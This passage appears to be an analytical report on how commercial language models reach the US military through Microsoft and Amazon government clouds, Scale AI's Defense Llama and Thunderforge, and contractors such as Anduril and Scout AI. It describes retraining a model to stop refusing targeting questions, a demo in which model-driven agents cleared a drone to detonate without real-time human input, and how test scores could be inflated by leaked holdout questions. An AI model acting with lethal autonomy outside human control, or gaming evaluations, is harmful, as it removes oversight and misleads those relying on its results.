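Amazon's promises for those clouds are narrower or older. When AWS put GPT-5.4 on GovCloud in June 2026, it said that customers' data would stay within GovCloud and would never train models (AWS, 2026). That promise would still allow Amazon to store the data there for 30 days. For the Top Secret cloud, Amazon promised in January 2025, well before the new rules, that it would not retain customers' content or share it with developers.

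### When a version stops working

Microsoft does not change a model version's weights once that version is generally available in Azure Government, and it says that its security patches do not affect the outputs. But Microsoft decides how long the version remains available.

The standard schedule starts on the day the version launches in the commercial cloud:

1. After 12 months, Microsoft closes it to new customers. An Azure subscription that has already used the version can continue.
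2. About 90 days before retirement, customers can test the replacement in the commercial cloud. It reaches Azure Government about 30 days before retirement.
3. Microsoft sends warnings at least 60 days and at least 30 days ahead.
4. After 18 months, Microsoft retires the version, and every request to it returns an error.

If a model's replacement reaches Azure Government late, Microsoft keeps the old version available there long enough to give customers at least 30 days with both. Microsoft automatically switches pay-as-you-go deployments to the replacement where a matching one exists, but customers who have reserved computing capacity must make the change themselves. In March 2026, for example, Microsoft retired the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in Azure Government and moved eligible customers to GPT-4.1.

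The schedule is awkward for a military. It runs from a version's commercial launch, so a version that arrives late in Azure Government can be used there for less time. A unit that needed a year to get its own security approval could find the version closed to new customers. A unit that is not allowed to put its data in the commercial cloud has only about a month to try the replacement on real work and find out whether it interprets reports differently.

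Microsoft can also retire a model earlier or later in Azure Government than in its commercial cloud. It retired that version of GPT-4o for every Azure Government customer six months before the date it had set for some commercial customers, but scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo to last three months longer in Azure Government. These rules cover the unclassified government cloud, and Microsoft has not published an equivalent schedule for the classified ones.

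### How GPT-4 reached Top Secret

Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, according to The Intercept (2024). It did not yet have any OpenAI models inside its government cloud, so Microsoft built a bridge to the commercial one. An agency's application and data stayed in Azure Government. Each query travelled over Microsoft's private, encrypted network to a model in the commercial cloud, and the answer came back the same way. (AWS has documented a similar bridge for applications in GovCloud.)

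Microsoft told agencies not to use controlled unclassified information to fine-tune the models (train them further on an agency's own examples). To protect confidentiality, it also recommended that agencies apply to change the filters and logging so that no record of their prompts would remain in the commercial cloud. But an agency that followed this recommendation also gave up Microsoft's human review.

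Many customers no longer needed the bridge after 6 February 2024, when Microsoft announced in *Azure OpenAI service is now available in Azure Government* (2024) that the service was available inside Azure Government itself. In May it placed GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). That cloud is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the public internet.

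Approval to use the models with sensitive data came months later. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) dates the service's FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approvals to September 2024. But Virtualization Review's *Azure OpenAI (GPT-4o) Chases Other Cloud AI Services with Federal Security Approval* (2024) reported the FedRAMP approval in mid-August, so the exact month is uncertain.

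On 16 January 2025, Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced that the service had been authorized for Top Secret use under the intelligence community's own security directive, about eight months after GPT-4 arrived in the Top Secret cloud. By then the service included GPT-4o. DISA authorized it for IL6 later, in early February, because separate authorities handle the two levels.

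GPT-4 was in a Top Secret cloud six months before Anthropic and Palantir announced Claude at IL6, which complicates Anthropic's reputation as the first frontier developer on classified networks. However, Microsoft rather than OpenAI had put GPT-4 there, and the model did not yet have full authorization.

Phillips also named several intermediaries building on the service. Palantir was an early adopter in the Secret and Top Secret clouds. Scale AI was working with Microsoft on software that drafts operational plans for two combatant commands, and the weapons maker Anduril had chosen Azure as its preferred cloud for AI work.

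By 2026 the classified clouds were no longer the slowest to get new models. Microsoft made GPT-5.2 available in both of them on 15 January, according to its *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026). Microsoft said that demand from its national-security customers had brought the release forward. That spring, the newest OpenAI model on Microsoft's list for the unclassified government cloud was still GPT-5.1.

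### The Pentagon's tests during OpenAI's ban

When Microsoft started these sales in 2023, OpenAI's policy still barred the use of its models by militaries or for warfare. The Pentagon experimented with them through Azure that year anyway, according to a 2026 WIRED report that Gizmodo summarised.

The evidence that Microsoft offered Azure OpenAI to the US government is stronger than the evidence that the Pentagon tested it. WIRED relied on unnamed sources for its account of the tests, but a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the government in 2023, and Microsoft's launch announcement that June invited federal agencies to sign up. Microsoft did not add the service to Azure Government until February 2024, so any tests in 2023 probably used the bridge to the commercial cloud, or the commercial service directly.

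Microsoft's position was that its own terms of service applied. This fits how it sells the models, since customers sign up with Microsoft and accept its rules. But OpenAI's published ban restricted what people could do with its models, and a reader could reasonably have taken it to cover every copy. Whether OpenAI could have enforced the ban against an Azure customer depends on its licence to Microsoft. The summary of that licence that the companies published in 2026 does not mention military use.

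Microsoft opened the service to government customers in general, and the Pentagon was one of them. OpenAI could apply its ban to its own customers, but the ban did not stop a military from using its models through Microsoft. Gizmodo called this a "workaround", which implies that the Pentagon or Microsoft set out to avoid the ban, but the known facts don't establish that.

By January 2024 OpenAI had changed its position on military work, and it announced a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Microsoft continued to sell to the military separately. The Intercept reported that Microsoft had pitched OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to the Pentagon for use with command-and-control software. US Africa Command later bought Azure services that included OpenAI's tools, saying Azure was the only cloud that could meet its needs.

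### Amazon's government and classified regions

Amazon brought Bedrock to GovCloud on 21 December 2023, a few weeks before Microsoft put OpenAI's models inside Azure Government. AWS (2023) described GovCloud at the time as one of five regions worldwide with the service. Amazon added models later, one at a time. AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced the model's availability in GovCloud in July 2025, with approval for IL4 and IL5.

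Among its classified regions, Amazon first opened Bedrock in its Top Secret cloud, on 13 January 2025 (AWS News, *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, 2025). Customers could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write text, or an Amazon model that turns documents into numbers so that software can search them by meaning. The first version had configurable safety filters, but did not yet have Amazon's tools for building agents and for connecting a model to a customer's documents (AWS News, 2025).

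Bedrock followed in the Secret region on 22 November 2025. It launched there with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, Amazon's own Nova Lite and another search model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025). Palantir and Anthropic had announced a year earlier that Claude was running on Amazon's cloud at IL6. Palantir's first Secret copy probably ran on SageMaker, the other Amazon service in that arrangement, because Bedrock wasn't yet generally available at that level.

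| Cloud | OpenAI's models on Azure | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Government, unclassified | Available February 2024; IL4 and IL5 approval September 2024 | Available December 2023; OpenAI's GPT models from June 2026 |
| Secret | IL6 authorization February 2025 | Available November 2025, with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 |
| Top Secret | Installed May 2024; authorized January 2025 | Available January 2025, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

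These dates complicate Emil Michael's complaint about relying on one vendor. OpenAI's models had authorization for Secret work on Azure from February 2025, and Palantir was already using them there, but Maven depended on Claude until 2026. A second model on another cloud could not reduce that dependence until someone connected it to Maven. On Amazon's cloud, the Pentagon did have few options. When Bedrock opened in the Secret region, the only alternative to Claude for generating text was Nova Lite, one of Amazon's smaller models.

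### Azure after exclusivity

Microsoft's special position in military sales began to weaken in the autumn of 2025, when it let OpenAI work with rival clouds to serve national-security customers. On 17 March 2026, OpenAI signed a deal to sell its models through AWS to US defence and other government agencies for classified and unclassified work, Sriram reported for Reuters. The deal gave OpenAI another way to deliver on a classified contract it had made directly with the Pentagon a few weeks earlier.

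The general exclusivity ended on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI announced an amended agreement with Microsoft (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. The products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot provide what a product needs and chooses not to.

Amazon offered GPT-5.4 in one of its two GovCloud regions on 3 June, and OpenAI's GPT models were approved for IL4 and IL5 three weeks later, on 25 June, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Azure OpenAI's approval took about seven months in 2024, but Microsoft was seeking approval for a new service, while Amazon was adding models to one that already had it. By 24 August both GovCloud regions had GPT-5.6 Terra and the cheaper Luna, according to AWS's *OpenAI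 GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI now lists GovCloud among its options for agencies with sensitive workloads.

OpenAI has also started dealing directly with the Pentagon. For GenAI.mil, it accepted the "all lawful uses" term that Anthropic had resisted, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks on 1 May 2026. The seven included OpenAI as well as Microsoft and AWS, which host OpenAI's models.

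Azure remains important to the military because it is authorized at every classification level and contractors have already built on it. But Microsoft no longer has sole control over access to GPT models. If it refuses to waive a filter or retires a version too early, a customer may be able to get a GPT model from Amazon instead. To switch, the customer has to move its applications and data or connect them to another cloud. This is easier for an integrator such as Palantir, which already offers the same model through both clouds, than for a unit that has built its own software on Azure.

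## What does Scale AI do between model developers and the military?

Scale AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2016, first supplied military AI with people who label data, while Microsoft and Amazon supplied data centres and Palantir supplied a platform. It has since begun testing language models for the Pentagon and linking them into agents that help staff officers write plans. In one case, it also retrained another company's model to answer military questions.

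### Labelling military data

An image-recognition model learns from examples that people have marked by hand. To teach it to find trucks in satellite images, annotators outline the trucks in a large set of images, and training adjusts the model until its outlines match theirs. Engineers keep some of the marked images out of training and use them to measure how often the model makes mistakes on new ones.

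Scale does this work through its Data Engine, a system for building and testing such models. In *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, Kathryn Harris (2026), Scale's head of defence, describes annotators at a centre in St. Louis who label infrared, radar and other images for autonomous vehicles and for software that helps people recognise targets.

*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) puts the Army's spending on Scale's labelling since 2021 at more than $100 million. Toh and Ayoub work at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that wants tighter limits on military AI. *Scale's $249 million DoD Contract*, by the market research firm Sacra, lists a $90.9 million Army contract from September 2020 for labelled data and AI development, so the two figures may partly cover the same work.

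In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency chose Enabled Intelligence, a rival of Scale, for a labelling project worth up to $700 million, which includes turning satellite and drone footage into training data for Maven. Most military labelling supports image recognition rather than language models, but Scale's Data Engine also supplied training data for Defense Llama, the company's military language model.

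### Testing language models for the Pentagon

In February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Scale a one-year contract to develop a way of testing language models for military use. The announcement did not include the contract's value. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing and evaluating* (2024) explained that the usual method, counting a model's errors, needed to change for language models. A tester can count errors when a model identifies cats in pictures, because each picture either contains a cat or doesn't. But a language model might give five accurate answers to the same question, and differences in wording could change what each one means.

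Scale planned to work in stages:

1. People inside the department help write questions and model answers.
2. Several layers of reviewers check that each answer is as good as a capable person in the military would give.
3. Scale keeps these pairs as "holdout" data, which testers use to examine models and keep out of training. A model that had trained on the answers could score well by repeating them.
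4. Testers run existing language models on the questions and summarise the results in a model card, a short document on what a model is suitable for and how well it performs.

The office wanted to automate much of this so that officials could quickly get a rough idea of where a new model was likely to fail. It also wanted each model eventually to alert officials when it strayed outside the subjects testers had covered. One early set of questions would test how well models organise the findings of after-action reports. Scale said in a press release that it would build the tests into its own evaluation platform. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any of the resulting model cards.

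### Donovan

Donovan is Scale's nearest equivalent to Palantir's AIP. Planners and intelligence staff use it to question language models about large collections of documents. According to The Intercept (2024), Scale announced in 2023 that its system was the first large language model on a classified network and that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it for "decision-making". The corps was also trying out Maven at the time.

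Donovan can run more than one model and show their answers side by side. Scale offers it on the military's unclassified and Secret networks and on the intelligence community's Top Secret network. Scale also sells the GenAI Platform, which government staff can use to retrain, test and deploy models themselves.

### Defense Llama

Scale announced Defense Llama on 4 November 2024 as a version of Meta's Llama 3 for national-security users, available only inside Donovan. The same day, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies, after previously prohibiting military use in its terms. But DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that Scale had spent the previous year adapting the model and that people in some combatant commands were already using it. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) described the model as a collaboration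 with Meta, so Meta presumably agreed to the work before it changed its public terms.

The project began because commercial models refused too many military questions. Developers train them not to discuss warfare with the general public, and the models still refused when approved officials used them on secure networks. Dan Tadross, then Scale's head of federal delivery, said an officer in the middle of an exercise might be told to seek a diplomatic solution, and then "you slam the laptop closed."

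Scale changed the model's weights in two ways. It first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the responses its makers want. The training data combined military doctrine, international humanitarian law, and Pentagon policies on armed conflict and AI ethics. Scale then adjusted the tone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People following the intelligence community's style guides read the model's responses and supplied the kind they would have preferred.

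Tadross demonstrated Defense Llama to DefenseScoop alongside an unnamed commercial model. He asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian building. Defense Llama gave a long answer that mentioned the hardness of the target, its distance from civilians and the time available. The commercial model replied with an apology that the question was outside its scope. It also refused to describe the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, which Defense Llama covered in several paragraphs.

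Two questions chosen by the seller show that the retraining reduced refusals, but they don't show whether the answers were good enough to use. Tadross would not name the units or networks that had the model, and Scale did not announce a separate contract value for it.

### The bomb question

Scale advertised Defense Llama on its website with a similar exchange. A hypothetical user asked which JDAMs (unguided bombs fitted with guidance kits) an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. The model suggested three bombs, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds.

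The Intercept showed the exchange to munitions and targeting experts, who found it useless or worse. Trevor Ball, a former Army explosives technician, pointed out that the answer gave the wrong designation for a warhead and that the US has no 500-pound penetrating bomb. The user's request for a JDAM and the destruction of the building had also ruled out the weapons that forces normally use to limit collateral damage. Ball said no one could give useful advice about a building knowing only that it was concrete. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, warned that a non-specialist would be less likely to notice the technical errors.

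Scale replied that the image was marketing and did not represent what a deployed model would produce. A spokesperson called the comparison "ridiculous", and the company added a caption saying the image was for demonstration only. It did not answer when asked whether military customers used the model this way.

The advertisement is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of the working product, but it does point to a risk in removing refusals. A targeting officer would have questioned the request before recommending a bomb, and a model trained to answer more readily may be less likely to question it.

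### Thunderforge

Scale's largest publicly described planning project is Thunderforge. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying from technology companies, awarded Scale the prototype contract on 5 March 2025. Defense One (2025) reported that DIU did not disclose the contract's value. The first customers were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, with other combatant commands to follow if the system did well.

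Planning a large operation means collecting information about targets, the readiness of units, transport timetables, the strength of bridges and stocks of ammunition, much of it from old and incompatible computer systems. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) estimated that gathering it takes hundreds of staff hours. DIU wanted software that could summarise this information, draft plans and orders, and run automated wargames to compare the advantages and risks of different courses of action, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). It was also interested in audit trails for the AI's recommendations.

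Scale leads the project and builds the agents. Anduril contributes modelling and Lattice, its software for combining data from drones and other sensors. Microsoft supplies language models, and Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that Scale would also use Google's AI tools. Microsoft has described this work as part of its Azure OpenAI business, so some of the models are probably OpenAI's. In that case, OpenAI's models would reach planners in Hawaii through Microsoft and then Scale.

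beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an extract from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes the design. Each agent acts as a digital staff officer and can draw on several models. The agents examine a plan in parallel, each from the point of view of a different military domain, and look for weaknesses that human planners have missed. The finished system would also query internal databases and run the military's own simulations, and the agents would combine their analyses for a planner to consider.

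Scale promised that the tools would always be "under human oversight". Tadross described a shift from being "in the loop", managing a single process closely, to being "on the loop", judging options the agents generate. He also said the project was for planning and strategy, and would not help front-line soldiers make decisions about using weapons. Bob Stephenson, Indo-Pacific Command's director of requirements and resources, hoped the technology would eventually go further and help the command understand "what's going on in the fight", according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

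The command tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Bryce Goodman, who led the programme for DIU, acknowledged that language models still made things up, so a convincing plan might send a warship through Australia.

By October 2026 Scale had a favourable result to advertise. An unnamed research organisation found that planning teams using AI completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality, according to an item in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) that also promoted a Scale eBook. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the eBook, applies the figure to "strategic and operational planning time" as a whole. Mission analysis is only one stage of planning, so the advertisement overstates the finding. Even the narrower result is hard to judge without knowing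 how many teams took part or what tasks they did.

### From separate projects to a $500 million agreement

In September 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed an agreement with Scale worth up to $100 million, and in May 2026 it raised the ceiling to $500 million. Tadross, who by then led Scale's public-sector business, said the department had been "pushing the limits" of the original agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Harris lists customers in the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, defense agencies and the defense secretary's office. As with Maven, the ceiling doesn't show how much the Pentagon has spent.

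Any part of the department can use the agreement to buy data labelling, Donovan, the GenAI Platform or custom engineering. The buyer sends money to a central contracting office and starts a project without a new competition, and the AI office pays part of the cost. The Pentagon renamed the AI office in November 2026 and said existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

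The agreement is an "other transaction", a type of deal that Congress created to attract companies that don't usually sell to the military. Toh and Ayoub point out that these deals are exempt from many of the rules that protect the government in ordinary contracts, including requirements for competition and certified pricing data.

### Supplying models and testing them

Scale tests AI models with the military and also sells it AI products. Tadross told DefenseScoop that one product, Defense Llama, grew partly out of tests with combatant commands and the Marine Corps University, where models had refused officers' questions. On Thunderforge, DIU said Scale would provide both the agents and "GenAI test and evaluation expertise", according to a copy of the announcement on the website AI for Less Suffering.

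A company in this position could distort a test in several ways, even without meaning to. Scale helps decide what counts as a good answer. If it treats every refusal as a failure, a model like Defense Llama will score well even on questions that an expert would have challenged. Scale holds the secret test questions, and if they reach the people who train its models, the scores will rise without the models improving. It might also have to grade its other customers' products. When it won the Pentagon's testing contract, Scale called itself the leading testing partner of frontier AI companies, and its partners included OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.

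There is no public evidence that Scale skewed a test. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* argues that the company's combined experience in training and testing models and building applications makes it the Pentagon's "first-choice partner". This is a reasonable argument for letting Scale test its own work during development, since a company that has seen models fail on military questions knows what to fix, but not for relying on its results when deciding whether to buy.

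Scale does not appear to have replied publicly to the concern about a conflict of interest. Any safeguards would be in its contracts, and neither Scale nor the Pentagon seems to have published those terms. Department staff help write and review the test questions, which gives some protection because Scale doesn't set the standard alone.

The Pentagon could also hire another company to do the testing. Its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of the AI office, said it approved 79 companies in 2022 to compete for testing work, with up to $15 million available to each. The Pentagon and cloud providers tested Claude without Anthropic's supervision, so it is practical for someone other than the supplier to do the testing.

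But the department has been weak at checking its suppliers. A 2022 DIU review, cited by Toh and Ayoub, found that contractors left basic details about their algorithms out of the forms meant to check for responsible AI. It concluded that the department was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons systems. That office mostly works on weapons rather than chatbots, so the effect on Scale's products is indirect.

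### What Meta's stake changed

Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025 and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's main AI lab. Meta paid $14.3 billion for the stake, according to Briefs Finance's *Scale AI Just Won A $500 Million Pentagon Deal* (2026). Meta was already a smaller investor in Scale when Scale released Defense Llama, according to Fortune (2024).

Scale had always worked for companies whose models it might test, but this conflict of interest became harder to dismiss when one of them, Meta, bought 49% of it. Meta would benefit if Scale recommended Llama over a rival's model. The stake doesn't by itself give Meta control, and there is no public evidence that Meta has influenced Scale's choice of models for the Pentagon. Thunderforge relied on models from Microsoft, though Scale had chosen its partners before the sale.

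The stake has not visibly hurt Scale's military business. The Pentagon signed the $100 million agreement in the same year as the purchase and raised its ceiling fivefold eight months later.

### Scale in late 2026

Scale now recommends retraining a model only in special cases. In *The Anatomy of AI Deployment* (November 2026), Hisham Mohamed, who works in Scale's public-sector business, advises governments to build around a strong existing model instead. He divides a deployment into eight parts, of which an agency licenses only the weights from a developer. The other seven include the prompts, the tools, the agency's own data structure and the test set. He says rewriting prompts typically raises a system's score from about 70% to around 90% without changing the model. He thinks retraining makes sense when sensitive work must run on smaller models on the agency's own premises, or when no frontier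 model can do the task.

This account, like Palantir's low estimate of the model's share of an application, favours the company that sells everything except the model. The market for retraining has also changed. The Pentagon has asked OpenAI directly for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). By September 2026 the department had begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use, according to Vincent. If developers supply such models themselves, the military has less need for contractors to make models like Defense Llama.

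Scale is also trying to influence how the Pentagon adopts AI. In the four policy briefs of *Agentic Warfare*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) urged the Pentagon to buy AI faster, develop stronger testing procedures and use wargames to learn where AI helps planners and where it doesn't. They also wrote that AI is unreliable without humans. Scale's next customers may include makers of military hardware. BAE Systems has announced a partnership to put Scale's Data Engine and GenAI Platform into combat vehicles and other equipment, according to Janes.

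## How do weapons makers and other contractors build models into their systems?

The table sorts these systems by how many steps, taken by people or by other software, separate the model's output from the use of force, starting with the most distant use. This is more useful than sorting them by how physically close the model is to a weapon. BAE Systems' plan to put Scale's software into combat vehicles, for example, could bring AI models close to weapons, but a model in a combat vehicle might either schedule the vehicle's maintenance or help aim its gun.

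| Use | What the model produces | Status of frontier models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office and engineering work | Code, documents and analysis for a contractor's own staff | In use |
| Intelligence summaries | Answers about reports and sensor detections | In use, for example in Maven |
| Mission planning | Draft plans and suggested courses of action | In use in Maven; in trial in Scale's Thunderforge |
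| Operator interfaces | Commands for drones or software, from a person's speech or typing | In trial |
| Guidance and engagement | Steering a weapon, choosing its target or setting it off | No confirmed use in the field; one startup has demonstrated a system that draws on similar models |

A model used long before anyone chooses a weapon can still contribute to deaths. On 28 February 2026, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, intelligence maps failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. It also reports that the site was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the error, and officials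 told the New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. But a language model could easily repeat an out-of-date record in a summary.

### Engineering, intelligence and planning

Contractors build language models into their products and also use them to develop products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that defence contractors supply the government with products that integrate Claude and products made using Anthropic's technology. If an engineer uses Claude to write a drone's navigation code, the drone can run that code without Claude, but if a product queries Claude while operating, the contractor has to keep a copy of the model, or a connection to one, available.

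Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, appears to use language models from several suppliers. In March 2026 it said it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor for any portion of our work", according to Fortune (2026). The statement didn't name the suppliers or the tasks, so it doesn't show whether Lockheed uses the models in its weapons.

Boeing's defence division had no active contracts with Anthropic in February 2026. A Boeing executive told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company had once sought a partnership but that Anthropic was "somewhat reluctant to work with the defense industry". Yet Anthropic had been supplying Claude to the military through Palantir since 2024. Anthropic may have been more comfortable with a software integrator than with a company that builds bombers and missiles, but the claim that it was reluctant comes from one unnamed executive describing a failed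 negotiation.

Intelligence and planning tools involve models more directly in targeting. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". That phrase could mean anything from searching reports to proposing a list of buildings to strike. Scientific American reported that the Pentagon was not using Claude to carry out complex, multistep tasks on its own. This fits the accounts of Maven, in which people choose the targets and order the strikes.

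### Drone defence

On 4 December 2024, Anduril, the weapons maker behind the Lattice software, announced a partnership with OpenAI to focus initially on defending against enemy drones (Axios, *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*, 2024). The companies said they would combine OpenAI's most advanced models with Anduril's hardware and software.

An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One that OpenAI's tools would help Lattice's operators "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately" (*Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, 2024). In a typical defence, radar and cameras detect an object and conventional software tracks it. An operator must then decide whether it is hostile and how to respond. A language model could help by briefly summarising the track, recent intelligence and reports from nearby units. On this account, the model informs the operator's decision but doesn't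 fire weapons.

The companies did not disclose the financial terms. Defense One suggested that the collaboration might be linked to a new $100 million Pentagon contract under which Anduril would organise large volumes of battlefield data. In its press release, Anduril (2024) promised "robust oversight" of the collaboration, which could mean oversight by the government, the companies' own staff or an outside body.

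Anduril's counter-drone business has grown since then. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) reported that October that the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit had chosen the company as the winner of a competition for counter-drone fire control. Fire control directs a weapon onto a target, so it is closer to the use of force than the help OpenAI and Anduril had described.

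The award is good evidence that the Army wants Anduril's software, but not that the software includes an OpenAI model. Fire control needs fast, predictable calculations, and large language models are poorly suited to those. Two years after the announcement, there is no public confirmation that US forces use OpenAI's models in Lattice.

### Headsets and voice commands

Anduril's headset project has gone further, at least in hardware. The Army originally hired Microsoft to develop a headset that would overlay information on a soldier's view, but soldiers complained about its weight and shape, and some reported nausea. Anduril took over the contract in 2025 and announced that May that Meta would help it build headsets for the military (Bort, 2025, *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military*).

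The Army soon replaced the programme with Soldier Borne Mission Command and awarded prototype contracts to Anduril, Elbit Systems of America and Rivet, a startup backed by Palantir. The Anduril–Meta team and Rivet were each to deliver hundreds of headsets for testing, according to UploadVR's *The US Army Will Test Hundreds Of Anduril & Rivet AR Headsets*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anduril had delivered its first-phase systems, tested equipment with the 75th Ranger Regiment near Seattle and begun moving to the second phase.

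Soldiers have tried the headset, but it is still a prototype. Meta's role doesn't prove that the headset contains a Meta language model, since Meta also makes consumer headsets. Anduril has been testing Meta's Llama alongside Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The model would turn a soldier's spoken request, such as for a casualty evacuation or a route around a restricted area, into commands for other software. Lattice would supply the data and carry out the commands.

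A contractor that tests three developers' models for the same job can choose one based on the developers' terms as well as the models' performance. Llama has an advantage for infantry because Anduril could run a small version on equipment that soldiers carry, without a connection to a data centre. Closed models such as Claude and Gemini normally need that connection, unless the developer agrees to supply a copy for local use.

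Rivet wants to go further. Its chief executive envisions a soldier commanding an AI agent, which then commands the robots and drones, according to *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026). As of October 2026, this is the company's ambition rather than a description of equipment in use.

OpenAI has a similar role in a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled software for drone swarms. *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites several people who said that OpenAI had partnered with two of the competing companies. If a commander said "search the far side of the river", OpenAI's technology would convert this into a digital instruction, and other software would fly the drones. Two of the people said that OpenAI's technology would not operate the swarm, connect to its weapons or have authority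 over targeting.

The protection this division offers depends on which instructions the swarm accepts. If a spoken order can start an attack, a mistranslation could start the wrong one, even though the model has no authority to choose a target. The designers could reduce this risk by displaying each instruction and waiting for the commander to confirm it. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and described how the companies planned to use the model, so their account doesn't establish what a finished system would do.

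### Guidance and engagement

Software that steers a drone has to react within fractions of a second, and an enemy may be jamming the drone's radio link. The largest language models are too slow and need too much computing power to run on a small aircraft, so weapons makers generally use smaller, specialised models. These can make a drone autonomous without a frontier model on board. The New York Times reported in August 2026 on the use of fully autonomous drones with machine-learning software running on Nvidia chips, according to The Intercept.

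The Air Force is buying its first "drone wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters, separately from the software that controls them. Novelly (2026) reports in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* that those two companies won contracts to build the aircraft, while six others are competing to develop the autonomy software. The Air Force could in principle change the software and keep the aircraft, much as Maven's users changed language models and kept Maven. But "autonomy software" is a broad term, and the competition is not evidence that language models will fly these aircraft.

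The startup Scout AI has come closest to publicly connecting a general-purpose model to a weapon. In February 2026, it released a video of a system called Fury controlling a ground vehicle and several drones in central California (Scout AI, 2026). A commander described the goal in ordinary language, and the model turned it into coordinated actions. Scout said it used real hardware, with no scripted control or manual operation.

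According to TechSpot, no human intervened in real time in what happened next. The off-road vehicle drove to a set point, launched its drones and sent them towards an unarmed truck. Each machine worked as an agent that issued its own commands to the software driving or flying it. The system then cleared one drone to detonate an explosive charge on impact.

Scout's demonstration is stronger evidence than a statement of intent because the machines moved and the charge was live. But Scout ran it itself against a test target, with no enemy jamming and no civilians to distinguish from combatants. A successful video also doesn't show how often the system fails. Scout's chief executive, Colby Adcock, told Wired that the approach draws on foundation models from the largest technology companies, the same kind of general-purpose models that power chatbots. His description is too vague to establish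 whose model Scout started from or which developer's policy might apply.

OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to drop a similar restriction because, according to the District Court, it believed Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare. Yet both companies, along with Google and xAI, signed Pentagon contracts in 2025 that included refining frontier models for "autonomous systems", intelligence analysis and cybersecurity.

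Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that these contracts cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits. Their wording shows that the Pentagon wanted the developers' help with autonomy. However, an autonomous system can be a supply truck or a reconnaissance drone, and the government redacted many of the later additions to the contracts. The contracts are therefore weak evidence that any of the four developers has worked on weapons guidance.

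### Open weights on a contractor's own hardware

A contractor with its own copy of an open-weight model such as Llama can remove the model's refusals and install it in a vehicle with no outside connection. Neither step requires sending anything to the developer, so Meta would not learn from the software that a contractor had moved Llama from an office server to a drone.

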